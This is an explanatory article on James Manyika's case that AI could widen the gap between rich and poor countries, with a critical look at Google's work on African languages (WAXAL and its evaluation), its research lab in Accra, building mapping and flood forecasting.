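# James Manyika on AI, Africa, the Global South and linguistic inclusion

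## Manyika's background and the argument about an AI divide

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-born engineer and technology executive who argues that artificial intelligence could widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governments and companies act to prevent it. He is senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and he co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. His argument concerns the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Many people there lack affordable internet, devices or electricity, a gap known as the digital divide. Manyika worries that a second gap, the AI divide, will open within the first, between countries that can build, adapt, use and help govern AI and countries that cannot.

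### From Harare to Google

Manyika went to primary school in Mbare, the oldest township of Harare, and then to Prince Edward School. He took a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Zimbabwe in 1989, according to Bulawayo24's *Mbare boy scales high to rule Google*. He came to AI by chance while looking for an undergraduate project, as he recalled in an interview for Greylock, an American venture-capital firm. A visiting researcher from Canada, a former student of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, suggested that he build a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), and Manyika had to ask what that was. Elsewhere he has dated his start in AI to the 1990s, which does not fit a 1989 degree.

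Manyika then earned a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford, worked as a visiting scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and had a long career at the consultancy McKinsey. He led its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, for more than 12 years, according to Lever for Change's *James Manyika*. The institute also studied Africa's digital economy. *Lions Go Digital* (2013), which Manyika co-wrote, estimated that the internet could add $300 billion to Africa's annual output by 2025 if it spread the way mobile phones had.

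Manyika had left McKinsey for a newly created post at Google by January 2022, according to McKinsey's *James Manyika*. He became responsible for Google Research, the company's main research division, in April 2023, though the date comes from a single encyclopedia entry, *James Manyika*. Google had already opened its Accra laboratory by then.

Manyika draws two lessons from his childhood, one about oppression and one about scarcity. In a TIME profile, which The Herald reprinted in Zimbabwe as *Manyika named among most influential people in AI*, he said that growing up under Rhodesia's system of racial rule had a "deep impact" on how he thinks about AI and which outcomes people should prevent. The profile gives the example of an oppressive government using facial recognition. Google's *Creating Digital Pathways for All* (2025) quotes him telling Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank,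 in March 2025 that in southern Africa "information and education were things that I didn't have access to". Manyika went through school and university in Harare, so the remark makes more sense as a comparison with what a student with a phone and a good connection can now look up.

### The steps of the argument

Manyika's argument starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in every sector, as electricity is. In *How we can create an environment for AI investments and partnerships*, a March 2024 article for African Business, he reasons that AI's effect on productivity will therefore be largest where many firms apply it across big sectors such as farming, manufacturing and public services. He also argues that these gains are not automatic. A country needs compute (the processing power to train, adapt and run AI models), data and access to models, as well as connectivity,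 electricity, skilled people, and local firms and researchers who build things their neighbours will use.

These requirements depend on one another. Manyika writes that without connectivity, devices and reliable power "nothing else happens", so a country with excellent programmers and daily power cuts may get very little from AI. Bulawayo24 reported that at a 2024 UN conference in Victoria Falls, he put broadband access at 34 percent in Africa and 66 percent worldwide. Countries that lack several of these requirements fall behind, and he concludes that they need both investment and "enabling" policy, by which he means rules that encourage useful applications as well as restrain dangerous ones.

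The step about falling behind has decent support. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Africa and Latin America together hold about 3% of the world's AI compute, and that only 32 countries host data centres built for AI. Brookings also cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the year's surveys, gives Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 as 28.8% and 16.2%. Use rose in both groups, and the gap between them grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, though the ratio barely changed.

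The size of the economic gain is much less certain. In *Turning AI’s Opportunity into Reality for Africa*, Manyika (2025) cites an estimate from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, that AI could add up to $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. Brookings puts the figure at $1.2 trillion for the same year. The argument holds even at the lower estimate, but a finance minister choosing between a data centre and a power line would want to know which estimate is more reliable.

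### Six priorities in 2024, five in 2025

Manyika has twice turned the requirements into a list of actions for Africa, in the March 2024 article and in April 2025 for the Global AI Summit on Africa.

| Subject | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI foundations | Compute, data, access to models, AI expertise | Compute only, through cloud data centres |
| Infrastructure | Connectivity, data and devices, reliable electricity | Broadband and "other infrastructure" |
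| Skills | Schooling and workplace training | AI skills and science education |
| Research | No separate priority | African research and development capacity |
| Local firms | Universities, start-ups, venture capital | Much the same, in dozens of places |
| Partnerships | At home and abroad | Across the continent and worldwide |
| Continental market | A priority of its own | Part of the point about local firms |

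The later list adds a heading for African research. It also merges compute and infrastructure into one item and no longer mentions electricity, devices, data or access to models. Manyika does not seem to have changed his mind about them, because he still named electricity, data and models in the World Bank conversation, which Google published eight days earlier. The omissions are more likely because the April priorities come from Google's own policy blueprint for Africa. What remains under infrastructure is close to what Google builds and sells, and Manyika illustrates it with Google's undersea and overland cables and its new cloud region in South Africa.

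### Missed use, and a say in the rules

Manyika mentions the risks that most lists cover, which are that AI makes mistakes, pursues the wrong aim or is put to bad use, but he ranks another above them. "For me the most profound risk remains the risk of missed use", he writes, using a term he met through the UN advisory body. Missed use is the failure to gain a benefit that AI could have brought. Because the harm comes from omission, it has no culprit and rarely makes the news. For example, Manyika told Banga that 30 to 40% of people with tuberculosis in the developing world go undiagnosed. If an AI tool could find some of them and nobody deploys it, they stay ill, but their illness won't be reported as an AI incident.

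That is a good reason to count missed use as a risk, but ranking it first requires some way of comparing lost benefits with possible disasters, and Manyika does not offer one. He has also taken the disasters seriously for years. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, as The Herald notes. In October 2026, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he had told Bloomberg that any existential risk has to be taken seriously, and that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." He described oversight as a job for industry, government and society together.

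The two positions are compatible if they apply to different things. A government might slow the training of the most powerful new systems while speeding the adoption of older, well-understood tools in clinics. The positions conflict when a beneficial product depends on the newest model, and someone then has to decide which risk should take priority. Neither the 2025 essay nor the remarks Kanchwala reports contain a rule for that case. The facial-recognition example points to another limit, because people living under a government like Rhodesia's would be glad to go without some uses of AI.

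Manyika's other distinctive claim is that the Global South should have a say in how AI is governed. In September 2024 he told Semafor, in *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024), that it should not be acceptable for the Global South to be left out, "both to benefit from [AI] but also to shape how this technology is governed". This goes further than the usual case for access, since a country could have cheap chatbots in every school and still have no influence over the rules that govern them. He also warned that progress could stall or turn harmful if some nations had no part in it. By Brookings' count, fewer than 10% of the world's AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South, and its countries mostly act as "rule-takers".

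### Does AI narrow gaps in expertise?

Manyika is optimistic partly because he thinks beginners gain the most from AI. He says people can use AI tools without much training, so the tools help beginners catch up with experts, which he calls a "levelling up" opportunity. He repeated the point to Banga, citing "empirical and experimental evidence" from many occupations.

The best-known evidence of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The company gave the tool to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled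 agents improved by 34%, and the most experienced hardly improved at all. The economists explain this difference by arguing that the software had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their habits on to newcomers.

That is strong evidence of levelling up within a workplace, and not only in rich countries, since most of these agents worked in the Philippines. But every one of them had a job, a computer, a steady connection and an employer who paid for the software. Suppose a novice resolves two issues an hour and a veteran three. With the assistant, the novice reaches about 2.7 and the veteran stays at three, which closes most of the gap between them. A second novice, equally able, works in a town with no reliable internet. She stays at two, so the assistant has opened a gap between her and the first novice.

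The second novice is the more common one in much of Africa. Brookings reports that only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills. Small models may help a little. Brookings describes InkubaLM, a compact South African model for languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, which can do many tasks on local devices with less computing power. Manyika told Banga that a large assistive effect would take extensive training. The levelling claim therefore depends on the same requirements as the rest of his argument, and is not a reason to worry less about them.

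### Is the Global South more optimistic?

In September 2026, Manyika said that the Global South is "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*). Surveys from that year mostly support him, and the gap may be larger than he suggested.

Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled with Microsoft (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry was concentrated mainly in rich Western countries, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A GlobeScan poll of 34 countries for The Economist found a wider spread. Nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam expected AI to improve life for themselves and for humanity, while in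 the United States, Canada and France more people felt negatively than positively about its effect on humanity (Parekh). The results of a survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries fit this pattern (allAfrica, 2026, *What Will AI Do for Us?*).

GlobeScan polled online, however, and in poorer countries the people online tend to be younger and more urban than the rest of the population. An online sample in Nigeria therefore leaves out many of the people the AI divide is about. Parekh suggests that the problem also affects the gloomy Western answers, since the same method produced them, but the effect is smaller in a country like France, where nearly everyone is online.

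Pew Research Center's figures, which Parekh summarises, are more sober. A median of 40% of adults in high-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI, against 31% in middle-income countries, and the comparison leaves out the poorest countries. Some countries were exceptions to this pattern. In an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, roughly as many as in the United States, but only 16% of South Koreans were. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found that people can be excited and concerned at the same time.

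The reason for the difference matters more to Manyika's argument than its exact size. He attributes the difference to varying perceptions of how AI can benefit society. In The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew's Moira Fagan offers another explanation, which is that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to destroy jobs. Many of the optimists have little experience with AI. On average 57% of the people in the Gallup survey had never used it, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In Kenya about 9% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, yet 85% told GlobeScan that it would change their lives for the better. These numbers show that people want what AI promises, but not that it has delivered, and optimism may fade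 as more people try it.

### Objections

The obvious objection to the argument about missed use is that it suits a company that sells AI, because it makes more AI the remedy. Manyika's 2025 essay does move quickly from Africa's needs to Google's cables, cloud and translation service. Global Voices' *The AI divide* raises a general version of this objection against Western business and governments, though not against Manyika, and questions who benefits from AI and what purpose it serves. The best reply is that a motive does not make a claim false, and that institutions with other interests say similar things. People's Daily's *AI有望成为发展中国家的“追赶加速器”* (2026) reports that the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report describes AI as a possible way for developing countries to catch up. A fair test is whether the proposed remedies go beyond what the company sells. The 2024 list passes easily because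 it includes electricity, devices and a continental market, while the 2025 list does less well.

Others object that talk of missed benefits plays down harm and extraction. Brookings uses the phrase "digital extractivism" for a pattern in which poorer countries generate data, firms elsewhere process it, and the value ends up abroad. Data labelers in those countries earn less and have weaker protections than those in the North. Manyika can answer that he never denies harm. His 2024 article covers bias, false outputs and disinformation, and in 2025 he wrote that "all of these risks" need work. This addresses the objection about harm but not the one about extraction, because neither article discusses the pay of data workers or who keeps the profits. The idea of missed use also leaves out these questions, since it covers only benefits that fail to arrive and not how people divide the ones that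 do.

Brookings reports that some Māori communities in New Zealand have refused to join projects that would bring their language into AI, because they don't trust technology companies with indigenous knowledge, and that they are building their own framework for controlling their data. This case is even harder for Manyika. If benefits lost through distrust count as missed use, the refusal is a clear example, yet these communities seem to think they have avoided a loss.

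The last objection is that access to foreign products is not capacity. Global Voices distinguishes countries that adapt a technology to their own needs from countries that can take part only through the technology's owners, and compares the second group's position to that of Africa's colonial economies. Manyika's stated view agrees with the critics on this point. He asks for African-led innovation, African researchers, and many more players developing models. He could add that almost no one can be fully self-sufficient. He told Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, that even most academic and national laboratories lack the resources to train AI models, and he proposed that they partner with the leading AI companies.

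Partnership on those terms still leaves the companies holding the models, but there are arrangements in between. India's government pays for a shared pool of about 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, and decides who may use them and at what price. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing shares its machines with researchers across southern Africa. Brookings presents both as examples to follow but concedes that many countries cannot yet afford anything on the Indian scale.

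## Extending AI to more languages

A country with reliable power and cheap broadband still gets little from AI if the tools do not work in the languages its people speak. AI works badly in most of the world's more than 7,000 languages because models learn from text and recordings that come largely from the internet. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have a small presence online. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text or recorded speech, however many people speak it.

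Bad translation can be worse than none. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's annual report in which a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken and a model translates this as "thrown away water".

### Manyika's leading example of inclusion

Manyika often uses translation as an example of how AI could include more people. When asked in Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023) whether AI could reduce global inequality, he cited Google's plan to go from just over 100 languages to 1,000. In the podcast *Reskilling the World for AI feat. Google's James Manyika*, he called the plan a "moonshot" and tied it to "access and inclusion". Google Translate is also the first example in his April 2025 essay on Africa.

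Manyika has overseen and promoted Google's work on extending AI to more languages since 2023, but he did not start it. Google announced the 1,000 Languages Initiative, a commitment to build AI that supports the world's 1,000 most spoken languages, in November 2022. Manyika already worked at Google then, but he took charge of Google Research about five months later. WAXAL, the company's largest collection of African speech, dates back to January 2021, a year before he joined.

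### Learning to translate without translations

Translation systems used to learn from paired sentences, such as those in a parliamentary record kept in both English and French. Most languages have very few such pairs. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, published in 2022 by Ankur Bapna and colleagues at Google, describes a way around this problem.

They first had to find text. A program can sort web pages by language, but this is harder for rare languages. Suppose a crawl of ten million pages contains 100 in a certain language, and the program wrongly assigns one in every thousand of the other pages to it. The program will return about 10,000 wrong pages and at most 100 right ones, so about 99% of the collection will be in the wrong language. The researchers therefore had to filter heavily, for instance by throwing out sentences that lacked words typical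 of the language.

They then trained a single model to translate, using paired text in 112 languages, and to repair scrambled sentences, using unpaired text in over 1,000, according to Human Progress' *Weekly Progress Roundup 65*. For example, the model has English translations for its Hindi sentences but not for those in Bhojpuri, a related language. It learns Bhojpuri vocabulary and grammar by repairing Bhojpuri sentences, and it learns how to translate from the Hindi pairs. Because the same network does both tasks, it can combine these skills to translate Bhojpuri.

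Google used zero-shot translation to add 24 languages in 2022. Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, describes the method as learning to translate into a language "without ever seeing an example". The model doesn't need example translations, but it still needs plenty of ordinary text in the language, so a language with almost no writing online gains little from the method.

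### Learning from speech that nobody has transcribed

Many people speak a language they rarely write. According to The Jakarta Post's *Google wants AI in one thousand languages* (2022), Google's Johan Schalkwyk told reporters that the company would therefore draw on videos, images and speech as well as web text, and would collect audio for languages with little written material.

Speech recognition has a pairing problem too, because a recogniser traditionally learns from recordings paired with transcripts, which are slow and expensive to make. Google's Universal Speech Model, which Yu Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, needed fewer transcripts. The researchers first trained it on about 12 million hours of untranscribed audio in more than 300 languages. They hid parts of each recording and trained the model to predict what was missing, which taught it how speech sounds fit together. They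 then trained it further on a much smaller set of recordings with transcripts, so that it learned which sounds go with which letters.

Google has since moved to newer models, although developers still train many speech systems on untranscribed audio first. In June 2024 it used PaLM 2, a large language model, to add 110 languages to Translate, which now runs on Google's Gemini models. According to McNeal's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026), Google replaced its previous transcription model, Chirp 3, with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe in August 2026. In *AI for everyone in every language* (2026), Manyika described this change of direction as a move beyond text translation towards models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed".

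Speech translation still covers fewer languages than text translation. By October 2026, live speech translation in Google Meet video calls covered 63 languages, according to Google (2026). That is about a quarter of the number in Google Translate.

### How far Google has come

Google Translate had 133 languages before the 2024 expansion, according to Digital Trends' *Google Translate just got its biggest update ever*. The expansion added 110, bringing the total to 243, which is consistent with Manyika's "almost 250" in April 2025. The latest count, from April 2026, is also "almost 250" (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

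| Date | Languages in Translate | Share of the 1,000 target | Share of 7,000 spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 133 | 13% | 1.9% |
| April 2025 | About 243 | 24% | 3.5% |
| April 2026 | About 243 | 24% | 3.5% |

Google Translate therefore supports about a quarter of the 1,000 languages Google is aiming for, and it already supported more than half of those when Google announced the initiative. Google added 110 languages in the three and a half years that followed. At that rate the remaining 750 or so would take more than 20 years, but the rate is a poor basis for a forecast because all 110 arrived in a single update. The initiative also promised AI models, not entries in Translate. But Manyika wrote that Google was working to expand the Translate number to 1,000, so it is fair to judge the company against that target.

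Translate supports about 250 languages, a small share of the world's total, but Yao says it covers 95% of the world's population. This is possible because a few languages have enormous numbers of speakers and thousands have very few. The remaining 5% is roughly 400 million people, spread over more than 6,700 languages, an average of about 60,000 speakers each. Going from 250 languages to 1,000 would quadruple the share of languages covered but add at most five percentage points of population.

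The remaining languages still matter, partly because the 95% figure probably overstates how well Translate serves people. Someone who speaks Dagbani at home in northern Ghana and knows some English may already count as covered. The 110 new languages had more than 614 million speakers, about 8% of humanity by Google's reckoning, but they included Cantonese, and many Cantonese speakers could already use Translate in standard written Chinese. Manyika conflated the number of languages with the share of people covered in 2023, when he told Marketplace that there are "something like 7,000 languages" if you want to cover over 90% of people. Fewer than 250 are enough, by Google's own later figure.

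### WAXAL

WAXAL is a collection of recorded African speech that Google Research and its African partners released in February 2026. The name is the Wolof word for "speak". The collection addresses the shortage of recordings that African developers could legally use to build voice tools.

The partners recorded people talking rather than reading aloud. They met participants wherever they were, showed each one pictures on more than 50 topics, and asked for descriptions in the participant's own language. The recordings include hesitations, tone and switches between languages that a script would remove. Paid local experts transcribed part of the audio. According to *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a second person checked over 30% of the transcripts, and the two versions differed in 4.8% of characters.

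A separate set of studio recordings is for building synthetic voices. *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) describes how community members worked in pairs to write scripts of 10,000 to 20,000 words and took turns reading and recording. Some used project money to build their own recording booths.

The published figures differ because the collection has changed since its release. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* has the launch numbers.

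| Source | Languages | Transcribed natural speech | All natural speech | Studio speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, at launch | 21 | 1,250 hours | Over 11,000 hours in the whole collection | Over 20 hours |
| Siyavora and Diack, March 2026 | 27 | 1,846 hours | Not given | Over 565 hours |
| Diack and colleagues, 2026 | 27 | 2,340 hours | Over 14,100 hours | About 247 hours |

Only about 17% of the natural speech is transcribed, and those hours matter most for building a speech recogniser. The other 11,760 hours are still useful for the first stage of training, when a model learns from audio alone. Of the 27 languages, 19 have natural speech for recognition, while Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba have only studio recordings.

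The number of languages depends on what counts as a separate language. Google's launch list had 22 names for 21 languages, probably because it listed Fante, a variety of Akan, on its own.

African organisations led the collection. Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana together covered the most languages. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organisation, worked with Addis Ababa University on several others, and Media Trust, Loud and Clear, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Senegal handled the studio voice recordings. Google mostly provided "guidance and funding", Abdoulaye Diack of Google Research told TechCabal in *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages* (2026). The partners own the data they collected, and they released it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially, if they give credit.

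### What the recordings are worth

Diack and colleagues tested whether the WAXAL data improves existing speech models. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds many words that nobody spoke. Tuning on the data cut the average error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, from 122% to 51%, and that of Google's small Gemma model from 98% to 43%.

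MMS, a Meta model built for low-resource languages, improved less, with its error falling from 51% to 42%. These figures slightly understate how much the data helped, because the first covers 17 languages and the second adds two that MMS could not handle before, including Ikposo, the hardest of all. On the same 17 languages, the error falls to about 40%.

A more independent test came in June 2026 from a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University Africa and LyngualLabs. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) compared five untuned models with five that the group had tuned on WAXAL, across all 19 languages with natural speech. It scored every model on recordings of speakers who were not in the training data. The table compares the word error rates of Meta's Omnilingual-7B, the best untuned model that covers every language, with those of two much smaller tuned models.

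| Language | Omnilingual-7B, untuned | Small MMS, tuned | Small Omnilingual, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 36.1% | 30.1% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 52.3% | 36.2% | 31.5% |

Tuning cut the average error by 31% with the MMS model and by 40% with the Omnilingual model. The MMS result is good news for places with little computing power, because that model is less than a twentieth of the size of Omnilingual-7B and runs faster than real time on an ordinary processor. The more accurate Omnilingual model takes four to five times as long as the recording.

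Error rates vary widely around the average. Luganda's, at 11%, is low enough for many uses. A ten-word question in Ikposo would be transcribed with about seven errors. For Lingala, an untuned version of MMS (29.5%) did slightly better than every tuned model. Olufemi and colleagues warn that, without further checks, the error rates are still too high for healthcare, where Manyika expects some of the largest benefits.

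They also tested whether a language needs its own recordings. For each of seven languages, they tuned a model on the other 18 and tested it on the one left out. Each time, the model did worse on that language than before tuning, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Giving a larger model ten transcribed examples of the missing language worked better, but was still 19 points worse on average than tuning that included the language. The test suggests that each language needs its own recordings, though it doesn't rule out all transfer between languages, because the model may have lost some of what it had learned before tuning.

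### Where the approach breaks

A product's list of supported languages can be misleading, because it may include languages that don't work. Whisper supports Amharic, Shona, Malagasy and Lingala, but in the WaxalNet tests its error rates without fine-tuning were 117%, 111%, 101% and 78%. On the first three, it made more errors than there were words. Whisper is not a Google product, and these results don't directly measure the quality of Translate. But they show why a count of 250 languages is weak evidence of inclusion until someone measures the quality of each.

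Measuring quality is difficult too. Many tests use people reading prepared sentences, which can be much easier to transcribe than conversation. Omnilingual-7B had an error rate of 12% on read Lingala and 35% on the natural speech in WAXAL. Counting word errors also gives only a rough idea of how much meaning a transcript preserves. Diack and colleagues had Gemini score this for transcripts from the tuned Gemma model, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. In one case, an Akan speaker described some women standing, but the transcript placed them at a shop counter. Native speakers checked 99 of the scores, in only two of the 19 languages, and mostly agreed with them.

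A model that learns the speech of one city may fail in the next district because the dialect differs. Manyika gives this as a reason for Project Vaani, a Google-funded effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India (Pollard). In November 2026, Google added 66 regional dialects to Gemini so that it would sound more accurate to local listeners (Cooper, 2026), though speaking a dialect is a different skill from understanding it. Many Africans also mix languages within a sentence, and word error rate can count a model's output as wrong even when any listener would understand it.

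Writing systems are a further obstacle. If a phone has no keyboard or font for a language's letters, people write the language without them or use another language, so the web has less text in that language and the spelling is less consistent. Models can also have trouble with scripts. After being tuned on Amharic, Whisper produced broken characters in 56% of its transcripts. Diack and colleagues attribute this to the way it splits Ethiopic letters into pieces. That can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller Whisper model that splits text in much the same way reached an error rate of 30% on Amharic in the WaxalNet tests.

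Some faults are obvious only to someone who knows the language. Native speakers who reviewed the WaxalNet transcripts found repetition loops in 14 of the 19 languages, including a Soga transcript that began correctly and then repeated one word more than 100 times. Automatic checks detected such loops in only about 1% of transcripts from the worst model, so they would barely change an average error rate.

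### Community-led work and who owns the data

These are all reasons to give speakers a leading role, since they can record the right dialects, spell words properly and notice when a translation is dangerous. Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language technology for African languages, works on this principle. Manyika wrote in 2025 that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was working with the Masakhane Research Foundation and the Gates Foundation to set up an AI hub for African languages. Outside money can pay for work that volunteers can't sustain, but it can also shift a community's priorities towards the languages and tasks that suit the funder.

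WAXAL has already led to research that a product team in California would probably not have started. Its partners made the first open collection of speech from Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. They found that asking these speakers to describe pictures in person worked better than giving them text (Siyavora and Diack).

Critics ask who will profit from WAXAL. Brittle Paper's *Speech Data for 21 African Languages Is Now Open Access* (2026) places it in a history of companies taking resources out of Africa and serving other markets first, and expresses doubt that African developers have the computing power to compete. The partners' ownership of the data only partly answers these concerns. They keep the credit and the right to use the data themselves, but under the licence they chose, they can't refuse a company that wants the recordings or charge it for them.

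WaxalNet is the best evidence on the other side. A largely African team used the recordings to tune more than 100 models and released them within months. The most accurate ones build on Meta's technology rather than Google's. The team tuned its Omnilingual models on two high-end graphics processors, so a well-equipped university could do this kind of work. But such a university could not train the original models, and the team still depended on foreign companies for those.

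Other arrangements give communities more say. The Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, lets them upload recordings and texts on their own terms. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data scraped from the internet. But a small developer in Kampala may find stricter terms as hard to meet as a large company does, or harder.

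In September 2026 Google joined 59 other organisations, including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, in a coalition that aims to help more than 3 billion people use AI in their own languages within five years. Their joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for consent, open data, shared tests and local ownership. It also calls for AI to work well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them", which is a better standard than a list of languages. A secretariat will track each member's promises, but members had not settled how to govern the coalition when it launched.

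## Google's AI research in Accra and its investment in Africa

Some of Google's work on African languages comes from its research laboratory in Accra, Ghana. Manyika cites the Accra team and a newer one in Nairobi as examples of the research capacity Africa needs.

### A laboratory older than Manyika's job

Google announced the Accra laboratory on 13 June 2018, about three and a half years before Manyika joined the company. Its first head was Moustapha Cisse, who grew up in Senegal. He wrote *Google AI in Ghana* (Dean and Cisse, 2018) with Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher who had spent part of his childhood in Uganda and Somalia. They pointed to a growing community of machine-learning researchers in Africa and argued that AI would do more good if more of the world helped to develop it. Dean told Quartz that Google chose Accra for its universities, a nearby branch of the African Institute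 for Mathematical Sciences and the company's experience in Ghana (*Google is making a big bet on artificial intelligence in Africa*).

Google planned to open the laboratory in late 2018, but Njanja, in *Kenya*, dates the opening to 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Google's research center in Ghana won't be the last AI lab*, the laboratory's remit covered healthcare, agriculture, education and general problems such as fairness in machine learning. Financial Afrik reported that Cisse started with about ten researchers, recruited from countries such as Israel, the United States and Canada, while Ghanaians trained to join them. Google's later posts about the laboratory do not give its size. Matias writes in *How AI is helping African communities and businesses* that by late 2022 the laboratory had taken in three groups of trainee researchers and Google had signed research agreements with five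 African universities.

In April 2022 Google announced a product development centre in Nairobi, its first in Africa. By 2025 it also had a research team there, and in July 2026 Manyika spoke of two AI research laboratories, in Ghana and Kenya. According to *5 ways we're bringing AI innovations to people across Africa* (Walcott-Bryant and Matias, 2025), the Ghana and Kenya teams helped bring 12-hour rain forecasts to Google Search across Africa in March 2025.

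In July 2025 Google opened the AI Community Center in Accra, a space for workshops, research exchanges and public events, and announced $37 million for African AI. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* itemises the money:

- $25 million for AI tools that forecast hunger and help farmers
- $7 million for AI education and online safety
- $3 million for the Masakhane language hub
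- $1 million each for institutes at the University of Pretoria and the University of the Witwatersrand

The total includes older commitments that Google had not announced before. Manyika oversaw Google Research during this time, though Google did not credit particular decisions to him in the announcement.

### Mapping buildings from satellite images

Open Buildings is a free dataset of building outlines, useful to planners in places with few censuses or poor maps. In *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) used images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground. People outlined 1.75 million buildings by hand in about 100,000 images. The researchers trained a neural network on most of these images to label each pixel as building or not, and software then joined neighbouring building pixels into outlines.

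This method would merge touching houses into one blob, so the researchers shrank every hand-drawn outline by a pixel before training so that the network would leave gaps. They also penalised mistakes near edges more heavily. They then used their best network to label 8.7 million new images and trained another network on those labels.

They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that counts an outline as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one closely enough. The extra training on machine-made labels raised the score from roughly 0.60 to 0.66. The system performed poorly around Timbuktu, where roofs look like sand, and tended to split large buildings in Cairo into several small ones. Users can discard doubtful outlines until an estimated 90% of the rest are right, but this also removes an unknown number of real buildings.

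The first release had 516 million buildings, from images covering 64% of Africa's land. By July 2025 the dataset had grown to 1.8 billion structures across the Global South. Rwanda's health ministry and the company SAND Technologies used it to decide where to put health facilities, according to Walcott-Bryant and Matias. *OpenHamoye* (2026), a mapping project for Nigeria, used it to find buildings in about 63% of the country's one-kilometre squares. The mapping work also benefited Google by quadrupling the number of African buildings on Google Maps.

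This project has the strongest claim to African leadership of Google's best-known African projects. Google credits the Accra team with it, and Cisse is one of the ten authors. But all ten worked for Google, and they ran the finished system on the infrastructure behind Google Maps.

### Forecasting floods

Forecasters usually tune a flood model to each river using years of measurements from a gauge. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poorer countries tend to have less data. In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023) trained one model on 5,680 gauges worldwide so that it could learn how rivers in general respond to weather. The model takes in a year of past weather, a seven-day forecast and facts about the land, and predicts a river's flow for each of the next seven days.

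To simulate rivers without gauges, the researchers excluded some gauges from training and tested the model on those, using only years also excluded from training. They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood-forecasting system, and scored both from 0 to 1, combining the share of flood predictions that were right with the share of actual floods that were predicted.

For floods of a size expected once every two years, the AI model did better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same day. The test gave GloFAS an advantage, because it had been calibrated on data from some of the same gauges and years.

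The researchers write that AI raised the quality of African forecasts to about the level then available in Europe. That is a large improvement, but scores were low to begin with. GloFAS's average score in Europe for five-year floods was only 0.32, about what a system gets if a third of its warnings are right and it catches a third of the floods. For the smallest floods tested in Africa, the two systems' scores did not differ significantly.

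By 2025 the forecasts covered areas in 41 African countries where 460 million people live. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and the UN's humanitarian office were starting pilots in countries such as Nigeria, using the forecasts to help people before a flood arrives. Google aims to reach 500 million Africans with its AI tools by 2030. If everyone living in a covered area counts as reached, the flood forecasts already nearly meet that target.

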